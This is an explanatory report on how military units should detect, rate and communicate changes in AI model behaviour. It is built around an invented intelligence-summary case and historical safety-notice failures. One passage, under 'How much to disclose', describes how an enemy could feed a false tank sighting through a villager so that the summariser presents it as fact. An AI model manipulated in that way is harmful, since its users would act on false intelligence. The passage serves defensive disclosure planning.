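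An intelligence cell may rate every change as level 3, since all its work could affect a decision. The evaluator can limit this by setting a threshold for each task in advance. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) counts a change as a behavioural shift only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the measure and the application. Its example of a model that gives medical advice uses a threshold of ten percentage points. The brigade might tolerate a change of that size in formatting, but not in how often the system drops caveats.

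### Three notices for the brigade

When the evaluator reads the 40 negative flips, she notices that 25 are in reports with *transliterated names*, meaning names carried over from another alphabet, often with several spellings. She divides the 1,000 reports accordingly. These figures, like the rest of the case, are invented:

| Kind of report | Reports | A right | B right | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
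| One unconfirmed source and a transliterated name | 40 | 36 | 17 | 20 |
| One unconfirmed source only | 60 | 54 | 45 | 10 |
| Transliterated name only | 210 | 189 | 193 | 5 |
| Neither | 690 | 621 | 675 | 5 |

B is slightly better than A on reports with transliterated names alone, but it is wrong more than half the time when such a name appears in a report from one unconfirmed source. An analyst can't see from a summary that a caveat is missing, but she can see the name and use it as a trigger to check the original. If she opens the original whenever a line contains a transliterated name, she will cover 25 of the 40 negative flips by checking a quarter of the reports. A rule about enemy armour can cover the most dangerous of the other 15.

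The commander gets two sentences:

> Since 0600Z on Tuesday, March 9, version B has written the morning summary. It is more accurate than version A on most reports, but in testing it mishandled 38 of 100 reports that each relied on a single unconfirmed source, usually by presenting a doubtful sighting as fact. Version A mishandled 10. Do not commit troops on the basis of a summary until the duty analyst has read the original report. If you prefer version A, the integrator can restore it within an hour.

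The analysts get a card:

> **Morning summary: version B since Tuesday, March 9, 0600Z (level 3)**
>
> Summaries are shorter and more often leave out that a sighting is unconfirmed, especially when the report contains a name from another alphabet.
>
> *Test report:* A villager says two tank companies are at the Dar Quris crossing, also spelled Dar Kouris. Nobody has confirmed this.
>
> *Version A:* Unconfirmed, one source: two tank companies at Dar Quris crossing.
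>
> *Version B:* Two tank companies at Dar Quris crossing.
>
> **Open the original report** before you pass on any line that contains such a name or mentions enemy armour. A sighting may be unconfirmed even if the summary doesn't say so.
>
> We have not tested intercepted messages. Report anything worse to the integrator's duty desk. This card expires on March 23.

The tester's record is for the integrator, the government test office and whoever has to investigate if something goes wrong:

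| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and exact version | Morning summary assistant, release 14; model B, file hash on record; system prompt 7, filters and server software unchanged |
| Effective time | 2027-03-09, 06:00Z, all workstations |
| Affected users and tasks | Intelligence cell, summaries of patrol reports; level 3 |
| Old behaviour | 900 of 1,000 correct; 90 of 100 with one unconfirmed source |
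| New behaviour | 930 of 1,000 correct; 62 of 100 with one unconfirmed source |
| Example pair | Invented Dar Quris report, run 20 times on each version; typical outputs on the card |
| Size and uncertainty | 40 negative and 70 positive flips; B's true rate on doubtful reports probably between 52% and 71%; A against itself gave 12 negative flips, 2 of them on such reports |
| Cause | New weights, since nothing else changed; reason for the link with names unknown |
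| Not tested | Intercepted messages, drone observations, several reports at once; link with names not yet confirmed on fresh reports |
| Required action | As on the operator's card |
| Means of reverting | Integrator, within one hour, until 2027-04-09; accuracy on other reports would fall from 96% to 90% |
| Contact | Integrator's duty desk |
| Expiry | 2027-03-23, or the next change to any component |

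Different readers need different documents. The investigator needs the file hash, for example, but the commander doesn't. Earlier research reviewed in *SmartNote* (2025) found that people's preferences for the contents of release notes depend on their background, and that developers and testers, for example, consider bug fixes essential. The evaluator should write the full record first and draw the shorter notices from it, so that they don't contradict one another. A language model could draft these documents, but Keep a Changelog warns that it has become easy to publish a fluent change log that no one has read.

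### How much to disclose

An enemy who captured the operator's card could exploit the weakness it describes by sending a villager to tell a patrol a false story about tanks that includes a place name with two spellings. The summary would more likely than not present the story as fact. This weakness is easier to exploit than one that requires network access, because the enemy can get text into the system by talking to a patrol.

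Keeping the weakness from the analysts would be worse, because it would still be there and nobody would be opening the original reports. Once analysts do open them, the enemy gains much less from knowing about the weakness, because the originals still contain the doubt. Secrecy also protects less if the enemy can buy the same commercial model and test it, although he wouldn't have the brigade's system prompt.

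A unit can tell operators what to do without describing the weakness behind the instruction. Suppose 50 reports arrive each night in the same proportions as the test set, and opening an original takes three minutes. Following the rule about names would mean about 12 or 13 checks, which would take just under 40 minutes, plus the time to check armour reports. The instruction "open every original" would reveal nothing about the weakness, but following it would take two and a half hours, so the assistant would save hardly any time. The integrator could instead have ordinary software mark the lines that need checking, so the card would only need to say "open the original for every marked line".

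Analysts who don't know the reason for a rule can't extend it to cases that its author missed. For example, a new report might concern bridging equipment and mention no armour or foreign name. An analyst who knew about the missing caveats might still check it, but one who had only learned to follow the marks would not. The card could therefore explain that summaries sometimes omit doubts about sources, without mentioning the connection with names. An enemy would probably guess such a general weakness anyway.

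The rest can go into a restricted annex. SPAWAR allows classified data in the version description to go into a separate appendix. The main document must refer to the appendix where the data would normally have been, so readers know something is missing and can ask someone with access. For the brigade, the annex would hold the failure rates by type of report, the link with transliterated names and the test reports. The effective time, the required action and the contact should stay on the card that every analyst sees, because she needs them to protect herself from the change.

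The supplier also needs enough detail to fix the fault, but may not have clearance for the annex. The evaluator can write a few dozen invented reports with made-up names, check that version B fails on them in the same way, and send those. The supplier's engineers could then work on the problem without seeing a real patrol report or learning where the brigade is.

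## Getting the notice to operators and commanders

The evaluator's card is useful only once the analyst on the night shift has read it. Armed forces have published almost nothing about delivering such notices for generative AI, but they have long experience of sending urgent warnings about aircraft, vehicles and weapons. One of those warnings failed in a way that a brigade could easily repeat.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

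On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting Dhahran's air base never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

A Patriot radar follows a missile by predicting where it will be next and then looking only at that patch of sky, the *range gate*. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started, then converted the count using numbers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. The loss grew for as long as the computer stayed on:

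| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On February 11, the office in Alabama that maintained the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift is proportional to running time, the limit follows from a single line of arithmetic:

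$$8 \text{ hours} \times \frac{50\%}{20\%} = 20 \text{ hours}$$

Army officials never worked this out. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other users weren't running their systems for 8 hours at a time. They did correct the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they sent Patriot users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. They didn't say how long "very long" was, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

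The battery at the air base had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it was last restarted no later than the day of the message. It couldn't have tracked a Scud for about 80 of those hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26. It had arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). Both dates fit if the tape took two days to cross the country. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport.

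The crew didn't need the tape to be safe that night. Turning the computer off and on again reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. GAO's summary of the message mentions no instruction to do this. A notice that the crew could have acted on might have read:

> **To all Patriot batteries:** Restart the weapons control computer now, and then every four hours. After about 20 hours without a restart, the radar looks in the wrong place and the system will not engage a Scud. A restart takes up to 90 seconds, so agree times with neighbouring batteries so that you are not all down at once. Keep doing this until you have installed the software released on February 16. Reply with the time of your first restart.

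Six restarts a day would have taken at most nine minutes in total. The number matters even for a crew that takes the warning seriously, because restarting once a day sounds cautious but would have left the battery unable to track incoming missiles for the last four hours of every day. A battery that followed this notice might still have missed the Scud, but its radar would have been searching in the right place.

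A notice can go out by radio while the corrected software is still on a truck, so it shouldn't wait for the repair. An evaluator who discovers the missing caveats on Wednesday should warn the analysts that day, even if the integrator needs another week to fix the prompt. She won't have a formula like the Patriot's, which gives the limit from one measurement, so her first figure may be as rough as "at least one in four doubtful reports, testing continues". That is still more useful to the analysts than "summaries may occasionally omit context".

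### How the US Army sends a safety message

The U.S. Army's regulation *Army Equipment Safety and Maintenance Notification System* (2009, revised December 2010) sets out the Army's standing procedure for warning units about dangerous equipment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Maintenance of Supplies and Equipment Army Equipment Safety and Maintenance Notification System* lists a newer edition from January 2018, so some of the offices and deadlines described here may have changed. The U.S. Army Reserve's *USAR Regulation 750-1* (2021) still used the main types of message for ground equipment.

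The most serious messages are *safety-of-flight* messages for aircraft and *safety-of-use* messages for ground equipment. They concern a medium or high risk of injury, death or damage, and normally require users to act before they next operate the equipment. An emergency message takes all or part of a fleet out of service. An operational message leaves the equipment in service but restricts its use, and a technical message requires work such as an inspection. Messages about lower-risk problems can't take equipment out of service. Recipients may ignore the lowest level, maintenance information messages.

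The 2009 procedure for a serious hazard runs roughly like this:

1. The command that discovers the problem phones the responsible offices if it looks like an emergency, and reduces the danger at once without waiting for guidance.
2. The programme office or the command that looks after the equipment drafts a message, within 24 hours in an emergency and 72 hours otherwise.
3. Safety, logistics and other offices review the draft, normally within 72 hours.
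4. A senior officer, no lower than a brigadier general or a civilian of equal rank, approves it. Only the Army's Chief of Staff or his deputy can accept a high risk that the message won't reduce.
5. The equipment command sends the message to the Army's major commands within 24 hours. They must acknowledge it within 24 hours and pass it to all their units immediately.
6. After three working days, the sender follows up with any command that has not confirmed that it received the message and passed it on.

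An emergency message could therefore take five days to leave the equipment command and still be on schedule. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within about the same period. For an AI service, the Army would need a provisional notice that a duty officer can send within an hour and that expires after a day or two unless a more senior officer confirms it.

The Army would also need a different trigger for its safety messages. These messages cover a "defect or hazardous condition", and version B, which is more accurate overall, has no defect in the usual sense. The trigger would have to include the loss of something users depended on, whether or not anyone calls it a fault. The operational category would then suit the brigade quite well, because the commander wants to keep version B and restrict what people do with its summaries.

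Deciding urgency is harder than the Army's risk matrix suggests. The equipment command can judge what a cracked rotor blade will do to any helicopter of that type, but it knows no more than a supplier does about how each unit uses an AI summary. It could send a provisional severity level with the notice and let each unit raise it for a particular task. A unit should have to talk to the sender before lowering the level, because a tired unit has a reason to want less work.

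The address list would need the most work. The 2009 regulation directs Army logisticians to build records of individual items of equipment, so that a warning can go only to the affected units and the rest of the fleet can keep operating. The equivalent for AI is a list of which unit runs which version with which system prompt. The platform's staff could compile most of that list for GenAI.mil, but they would also have to find out who still relies on each agent that users built themselves. The Army also keeps a record of foreign governments that have received its equipment and sends them the warnings. A coalition headquarters that reads the brigade's summaries would need warnings too.

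### Air Force orders and naval flight manuals

The U.S. Air Force uses *time compliance technical orders*. Its current procedure is probably the manual *Air Force Time Compliance Technical Order Process* (2023). EverySpec's *Air Force Time Compliance Technical Order (TCTO) Process*, a library's summary of the 2014 edition, lists the orders' uses as changing equipment within a set time, requiring one-time inspections, imposing temporary restrictions, and tracking how each system is configured.

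The orders have three levels of urgency. Immediate action is for conditions that could kill or seriously injure people or cause extensive damage. Urgent action is the next level down, and routine action covers everything else. If there is no time for a formal order, the Air Force sends an interim one as an electronic message. Writers may not set a deadline with "upon failure" or "upon accumulation". That rule would probably have ruled out "very long run times" as well. Some orders also set a date by which the work must be done or the equipment must leave service.

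This system works well when the unit's own mechanics make the change, because the equipment stays the same until a mechanic works on it, and that mechanic can record the work. With an online AI service, the model can change without the unit's involvement or knowledge, so an order about version B would have to cover what people do after the change. For the one-time inspection, the unit could compare every summary since Tuesday with its original report. The temporary restriction could be that nobody passes on a line about enemy armour without checking it.

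Naval aviation has a way of issuing changes that is closer to what the analysts need. Navy and Marine Corps pilots must follow the procedures in manuals called NATOPS. According to *Operational Manuals*, a Navy training text, routine changes to these manuals generally appear every 90 days, while *interim changes* go out in print or by message when vital operating instructions need immediate action. An interim change can alter what the pilot does without any modification to the aircraft, just as a behaviour-change notice alters what the analyst does while version B stays in service.

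The Navy's record-keeping is also worth copying. *NATOPS General Flight and Operating Instructions* (2016), issued by the commander of the Navy's air forces (CNAF), has a sheet at the front where the manual's custodian lists every outstanding interim change, with its number, originator, pages affected and purpose. The Department of Defense's *Inspectors General Checklist* includes a check that all NATOPS manuals are up to date with all interim changes. A brigade cell could keep a similar sheet beside the workstation, so that an analyst back from leave can see every notice in force on one page.

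However, an interim change has to amend an existing manual. The morning summary assistant might have one, but an agent that a sergeant built in an afternoon probably doesn't. The sergeant would first have to write down what the agent is for and how people should use it. The cell's sheet would also need a column for expiry dates.

### Choosing a channel

Nobody appears to have published a test of different ways to tell soldiers about a change in an AI model, so this comparison rests on how the channels work:

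| Channel | Who sees it | Works without a network? | Proof of receipt | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner in the product | Operators, while they are using it | Only if the software is local | A click | People dismiss it unread |
| Email | Everyone on the list | No | Weak | The list is out of date, or the message gets buried |
| Watch handover briefing | The incoming shift | Yes | An entry in the log | Details get lost in retelling |
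| Formal command message | Commanders and their staffs | Yes, by radio or courier | A formal reply | It is slow, or stops at headquarters |

A banner has the advantage of appearing when the analyst can use the information. Microsoft researchers published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in 2019, and the last is to notify users when the system adds or updates its capabilities. That guideline is for product design and doesn't cover people who rely on the system's output but never open the system themselves. It also refers to capabilities, while the brigade's problem is that the model has stopped doing something it used to do.

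The Pentagon seems to favour notices inside the product as well. In June 2026, its Chief Digital and AI Office announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said users would be "more likely to see notifications about program changes" there. This is plausible, since over 1.6 million people had used the platform by then, but it's a prediction and he gave no figures. "Program changes" may also mean new features and closing dates rather than changes in how a model answers. The office announced the move on June 23 and made it on June 26, so anyone on leave that week got no warning.

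A watch handover briefing is a good way to reach a small cell. The outgoing analyst can show her relief a summary from the night before and point out where the caveat should have been. Repeating the briefing at each handover until the notice expires also reaches people who missed the first one. The speaker should read from the card, because after several retellings "open the original if a line contains a foreign name or mentions armour" may become "watch out for foreign names".

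The commander probably never opens the assistant, so a banner won't reach him. He needs a formal message, and he should get it before the analysts get theirs if there is time, because it asks him to decide whether to keep version B and on what conditions. The card can then tell the analysts what he decided. Besides the warning itself, his message should cover:

- which of his decisions since the change relied on the new version's summaries
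- which neighbouring and higher headquarters receive those summaries
- which shifts have not yet confirmed that they read the card
- what the cell can do if he orders it to stop using the assistant.

It is easy to forget higher headquarters, such as a division that receives the brigade's morning page but doesn't use the assistant and isn't on any supplier's mailing list. Its staff may still read "two tank companies at Dar Quris crossing" and move a battalion in response. The Army's message system separates *action addressees*, who have to do something, from *information addressees*, who only need to know. The brigade could do the same with its notices, making the cell an action addressee and the division an information addressee.

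Units with poor connections need the notice in a form that can reach them. If a contractor brings a new model to an isolated network on a disk, the card should be on the same disk, and whoever installs the model should print the card before switching over. If a unit has only a radio, the sender should transmit the instruction without the explanation, to save time and because the enemy may be listening. The notice also has to identify the version by something the analyst can see on her screen. Two units may install version B a week apart, so a date such as "since Tuesday" would be wrong for one of them, and a unit still on version A might do unnecessary extra checks.

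### Confirming receipt

When one of the Army's major commands acknowledges a message within 24 hours, the sender knows that a headquarters has received it, but the crew in the vehicle may still not know about it. The regulation's checklist for local commanders includes a question about whether all messages reach the user level, which suggests that the Army knows about this gap.

The Army therefore also asks for reports that units have done the work a message requires. If the message sets no date, individual users have 15 working days to report but major commands have only 5, so a command's report could be due before its users' reports. In the Army Reserve, commanders must make sure that someone records each completed action in an online database, and the standard is that no equipment is past the deadline. Reserve units that meet only at weekends or for annual training get 30 days under the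 Army's rules, except for the two most serious types of message.

A database like that can show that a mechanic replaced a part, but it's much less useful for a notice that asks people to read differently, because there is no part to inspect. The brigade would do better to check what the analysts do. Under the card's rule about transliterated names, they should open an original 12 or 13 times each night. If the assistant's log for Wednesday night shows only three, the notice hasn't worked, even if the analysts have signed for it.

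The integrator could also lock the morning summary until the analyst confirms that she has read the card. The Army does something similar when it requires action on equipment before the next operation. A lock ensures that everyone who uses version B knows the notice exists, but a busy analyst can click "I have read this" in half a second without reading the card. One question about the content, such as which lines she must check tonight, would take perhaps ten seconds and be harder to answer without reading.

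A lock can be dangerous if it keeps someone out at the wrong time. An analyst who logs in during an attack shouldn't have to pass a quiz before she can see last night's reports. The lock should cover only the affected task, leave the original reports open and have an override that someone on duty can use. The Army allows temporary exceptions to its messages when combat or a life-and-death emergency is urgent enough to outweigh the danger, but only a major general or a civilian of equal rank can grant one, and they must tell the issuing command. A brigade cell can't call a major general every time a screen locks, so the watch officer could hold that authority instead. The system could log each override automatically so that the evaluator can later see which summaries went out under one.

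A banner and an entry on the cell's sheet are enough for a level 2 notice, because the usual checks would catch the errors. A lock makes sense at level 3, where an extra check is needed. At level 4 the task stops, so there is nothing to confirm.

### Too many notices

Every extra notice makes people slightly less likely to read the others. Suppose the cell uses six AI tools and each gets a new model every seven weeks, about as often as OpenAI moved its `chat-latest` alias in 2026. The analysts would receive a notice about every eight days, not counting those for changes to prompts, filters and document stores.

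Pilots have long had this problem. Before each flight they receive NOTAMs, short official notices about temporary conditions such as closed runways and broken lights, and a single flight can have pages of them. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night mistook a taxiway for their runway. Four airliners were waiting on the taxiway, and the plane descended to about 60 feet above the ground before climbing away. The crew had received a NOTAM that the parallel runway was closed, which would have explained why the lights looked different than they expected. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that they had not reviewed this information effectively. Both pilots were professionals whose own safety was at stake, so telling analysts to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough.

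Computer users also quickly stop noticing repeated messages. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment with security warnings, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. The experiment didn't test notices about AI models, but users would probably also stop noticing a banner that looks the same for a new colour scheme as for missing caveats.

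The most effective remedy is to send fewer notices. Level 1 changes belong only in the change log. Notices should go only to the people who do the affected task, so an analyst who never uses the assistant for translation doesn't get notices about translation. When a notice expires, someone has to remove it from the sheet, the banner and the briefing, or current warnings will be hard to find among the expired ones. If three changes take effect in the same week, one card describing how the assistant now behaves is easier to use than a separate card for each change.

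Whoever filters the notices will sometimes misjudge which ones matter. An integrator might decide that a change in date formats affects nobody, without knowing that one analyst sorts reports by date to spot repeated sightings. A complete log of changes limits the damage, because she can check it when her list comes out in a strange order. Concentrating tools on GenAI.mil puts notices in a place people visit every day, where they are more likely to see them, but notices about every other tool on the platform will compete for the same banner.

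### Withdrawing a model at short notice

Sometimes a warning isn't enough and someone has to take the model out of use within the hour. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how an AI developer could prepare to block certain users, limit how often people use the model, switch off particular features, forbid particular uses or shut the model down entirely. It recommends deciding beforehand what would trigger each step and who has the authority to order it, and arranging fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. The paper is a policy institute's proposal, based partly on cybersecurity practice, and it is mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse rather than errors such as a bad summary.

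They illustrate it with an invented case. A company discovers that people are using its model for cyberattacks and a campaign to destabilise a government, so it cuts the number of requests customers can make per hour. It tells customers by email and through the developer portal. Safety-critical customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services, keep full access. It contacts the other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to a different system.

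A brigade should be on the list of approved customers who are exempt from limits on requests. But if the supplier withdraws a model because its answers are wrong, an exemption would leave the brigade relying on those answers. The agreement with the supplier should treat these two cases separately. The email and the portal notice would also go to the integrator, and unless the integrator has a duty desk that can phone the cell, the analysts may learn of the withdrawal from an error message.

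The supplier can't withdraw a model from an isolated network. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposal to models whose developer still controls access, and Anthropic has no access to the Claude models on the department's national security systems. Someone in the government has to order the shutdown and someone at each site has to carry it out, so the site with the worst connection will be the last to stop using the model.

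Restoring version A is the easiest of the cell's three realistic fallbacks, because the integrator can do it within an hour as long as the old version is still available. Switching to another company's model keeps the assistant running, but that model will behave differently and may not have been tested with the brigade's prompt, so it needs its own notice. The unit should also check which model the substitute runs on, because a second product built on the same model would share the first one's outages and faults.

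Working by hand is the last resort, and people who have used the assistant for a year may have forgotten how long it takes. An analyst with two and a half hours of originals to read has to start before 0330 to finish the commander's page by 0600. If the order to withdraw the assistant arrives at 0500, the commander will get a partial page or a late one, and he should decide in advance which he prefers. For example, he might want every report about armour and river crossings first and the rest by noon.

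The withdrawal order can be short. It has to specify when to stop using the assistant, which fallback to use, and what to do about summaries the model has already written, since the commander may already have them. It should also name the person who can lift the restriction. Under the Army's 2009 rules, grounded equipment stays grounded until its instructions for release have been met or a further message releases it, and follow-up messages normally have the same type and priority as the first. Without such a release message, one shift may go back to the assistant because the screen has come back on, while the next is still reading the originals.

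## How people adjust to a changed system

An analyst who has used version A for months has learned, by checking original reports, that it nearly always marks a doubtful sighting as "unconfirmed", though nobody has written this down. When a line has no such mark, she passes it on without checking the original. This habit is sensible with version A and saves her hours.

By the brigade's invented test figures, that habit would mislead the analyst several times as often after the update. Of the 1,000 reports, 100 relied on a single unconfirmed source, and version A mishandled 10 of them. Suppose that each of those 10 lost its caveat and that the other 900 reports never needed one. Then 10 of A's 910 unmarked summaries were doubtful, or 1 in 91. With version B, it would be 38 of 938, or about 1 in 25. Early in an attack, when half the reports might be unconfirmed, it would be 1 in 11 with A and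 more than 1 in 4 with B.

### When a better system makes a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, built a game to study this problem. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label objects as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. She could also press "compute", which always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average:

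$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$$

Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. It might, for example, be wrong about every blue square. The researchers chose the correct labels at random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself, only at predicting when Marvin would be wrong.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the pattern of mistakes stayed the same, and for others it narrowed, for example to only small blue squares. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, while those whose update added no new mistakes did better.

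The payments help to explain this. Someone who always knew where Marvin would fail could earn at most 15 cents more from the update over the remaining 75 objects (75 × 0.05 × 4), while accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents.

Performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern, but they had an advantage over the brigade's analysts, because the game showed them the result after every object. An analyst may not find out that a summary was wrong until days later, if at all. Bansal and colleagues also found that workers learned a pattern more easily if it involved few features and had no randomness. Version B's worst failures involve both a doubtful source and a transliterated name, and even when both are present, it fails only a little more than half the time.

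Ordinary training does nothing to prevent an updated model from making mistakes that the old one didn't. In the same paper, the researchers trained one model to predict hospital deaths from 200 examples and another from 5,000. The second model was clearly more accurate, but with one common method it got right only 40% of the cases the first had got right. With a small neural network, the figure was 76%. Their full paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), concludes from three such tasks that the machine-learning methods of the time did not produce compatible updates. These were small classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to language models.

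### Automation bias and the replacement of Claude

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the system gave them no warning. Version B's missing caveats would lead analysts to fail to act, because nothing in the summary prompts them to open the original.

An update can create automation bias in people who had none. If the system gets worse at one kind of task and they keep trusting it as much as before, they now trust it too much.

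The Pentagon faced this problem on a large scale in early 2026, when it gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude there, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping the models was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias at Georgetown University, worried more about the staff, citing a "slightly heightened risk of automation bias" in the early stages. The magazine explained that people would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. It expected the heaviest users to be the most exposed, since they had built the most around Claude's strengths and weaknesses. This is expert judgement from before the replacement, but it fits what happened to Bansal's workers.

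Kahn's experiments give some idea of how readily people follow an AI's advice, although none of them involves an update. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

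People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when given AI advice. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer isn't a mistake if the AI is right, so these rates don't measure automation bias directly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier study. In rounds where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the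 time and civilians about 18%.

The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the cadets' better results in practice rounds. They think military training may explain it, but the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so there could be other reasons.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That probably overstates their distrust, because the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included every easy round with AI advice.

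A more important limitation for the brigade is that the experiment only covered people acting on wrong advice. It couldn't detect failures to act, so the cadets' good results may not apply when caveats are missing.

### Whether telling people is enough

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference among comparable civilians. The "not tested" line in a notice may therefore influence trained officers.

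A general warning that an update could be bad seems much less useful. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people and a simple AI agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers then offered a new version that best matched the corrections. For participants who received only a text notice and had to accept every update, 35% of updates failed to improve the agent's average score across 18 boards.

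The other participants watched the old and new versions of the agent play side by side and chose between them. One group saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and a third saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Although the researchers had told participants that updates could make the agent worse, when an update did make it worse overall, those who saw the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the largest score difference.

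The two groups were about equally satisfied with the examples, so asking analysts whether they found a briefing helpful would be a poor way to tell whether it worked.

The participants were not experts and the agent was not a language model, so the percentages may not apply to the brigade. The experiment also can't show how well people judge an update from a text notice alone, because the participants who got one had no choice to make. But choosing examples where the versions differ makes sense for summaries too. If the evaluator demonstrated version B on ten random reports, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none was among the 40 that B newly got wrong. The analysts would probably leave the briefing more confident in B.

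Examples also need to include the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were unsure of their own answers still changed them 61% of the time on the advice of a consistently unhelpful language model. Reliance fell to roughly chance only among people who were very confident in their answers and had feedback that the model was consistently wrong. In trials without feedback, unsure people changed their answers 89% of the time and confident people 44%. An analyst who reads a summary before the original has no answer of her own yet, so she is probably closer to the unsure group.

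Telling people about a system's mistakes can also make them distrust it too much. Version B is better than A on most of the brigade's reports, and analysts who stop believing anything B writes would lose that benefit. Distrust can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their ship's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

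### How pilots learn a new variant

Aviation has a formal way to decide how much training a change requires. Airlines often have several variants of the same aircraft, and a pilot who knows one can make mistakes in another, so pilots take *differences training*, which covers only how the variants differ.

In the United States, under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), a board compares each new aircraft variant with a base aircraft that pilots already know. It uses separate tables for differences in design and differences in manoeuvres, so it considers what the pilot has to do as well as what the engineers changed. The board then sets minimum requirements for training (what pilots have to learn), checking (how they show that they have learned it) and currency (how recently they must have had the relevant experience).

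Training has five levels, from A (self-study) to E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. To check the pilot afterward, an examiner can ask oral or written questions about the changed systems, test all the relevant differences, or repeat the full test.

The FAA can require training for changes that sound minor. An evaluation described in the Federal Register (2007) put a version of the Boeing 767 at level D because of differences in displays and switch positions. According to the FAA's *737 FSB Report* (2022), the agency's board carried out flight evaluations of one optional display for the Boeing 737 in April 2018 and added training requirements where necessary.

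### What 737 MAX pilots were not told

The most dangerous change in the Boeing 737 MAX was in software, where pilots couldn't see it. The aircraft had heavier engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling, so Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual with the FAA's permission. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in one of the crashes, told the US Senate that Boeing had made MCAS much stronger in 2016 without informing the FAA, and that the company wanted to avoid simulator training (Stumo, 2020, *Statement of Michael Stumo*). Stumo was one of Boeing's strongest critics, but Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's board about MCAS. The FAA approved level B training, which pilots could complete on a computer.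 In April 2018, the board judged a business-jet version of the MAX functionally equivalent to an older 737.

On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. About a week later, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots that a false reading could push the nose down and told them to use an existing emergency procedure. Those warnings didn't name MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later, and US pilots complained that nobody had fully briefed them on the system. In March 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX after another false reading, and that aircraft crashed too. The two crashes killed 346 people.

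The FAA's 2019 draft training requirements added MCAS, including how it could fail, to pilots' ground training but did not require simulator training (AVweb, *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements*). The October 2020 draft went further and required every pilot to experience MCAS in a full flight simulator (AIN, 2020).

Better pilot training would not have fixed the design. The FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Retraining operators would be an equally poor response to a level 4 fault in an AI system.

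The case supports basing the amount of training on what users may have to do, even if the change looks small to engineers. It also suggests that a company shouldn't decide how much training its own product needs, because customers prefer products that need less. An integrator with a 30-day deadline has a similar reason to say that a card is enough.

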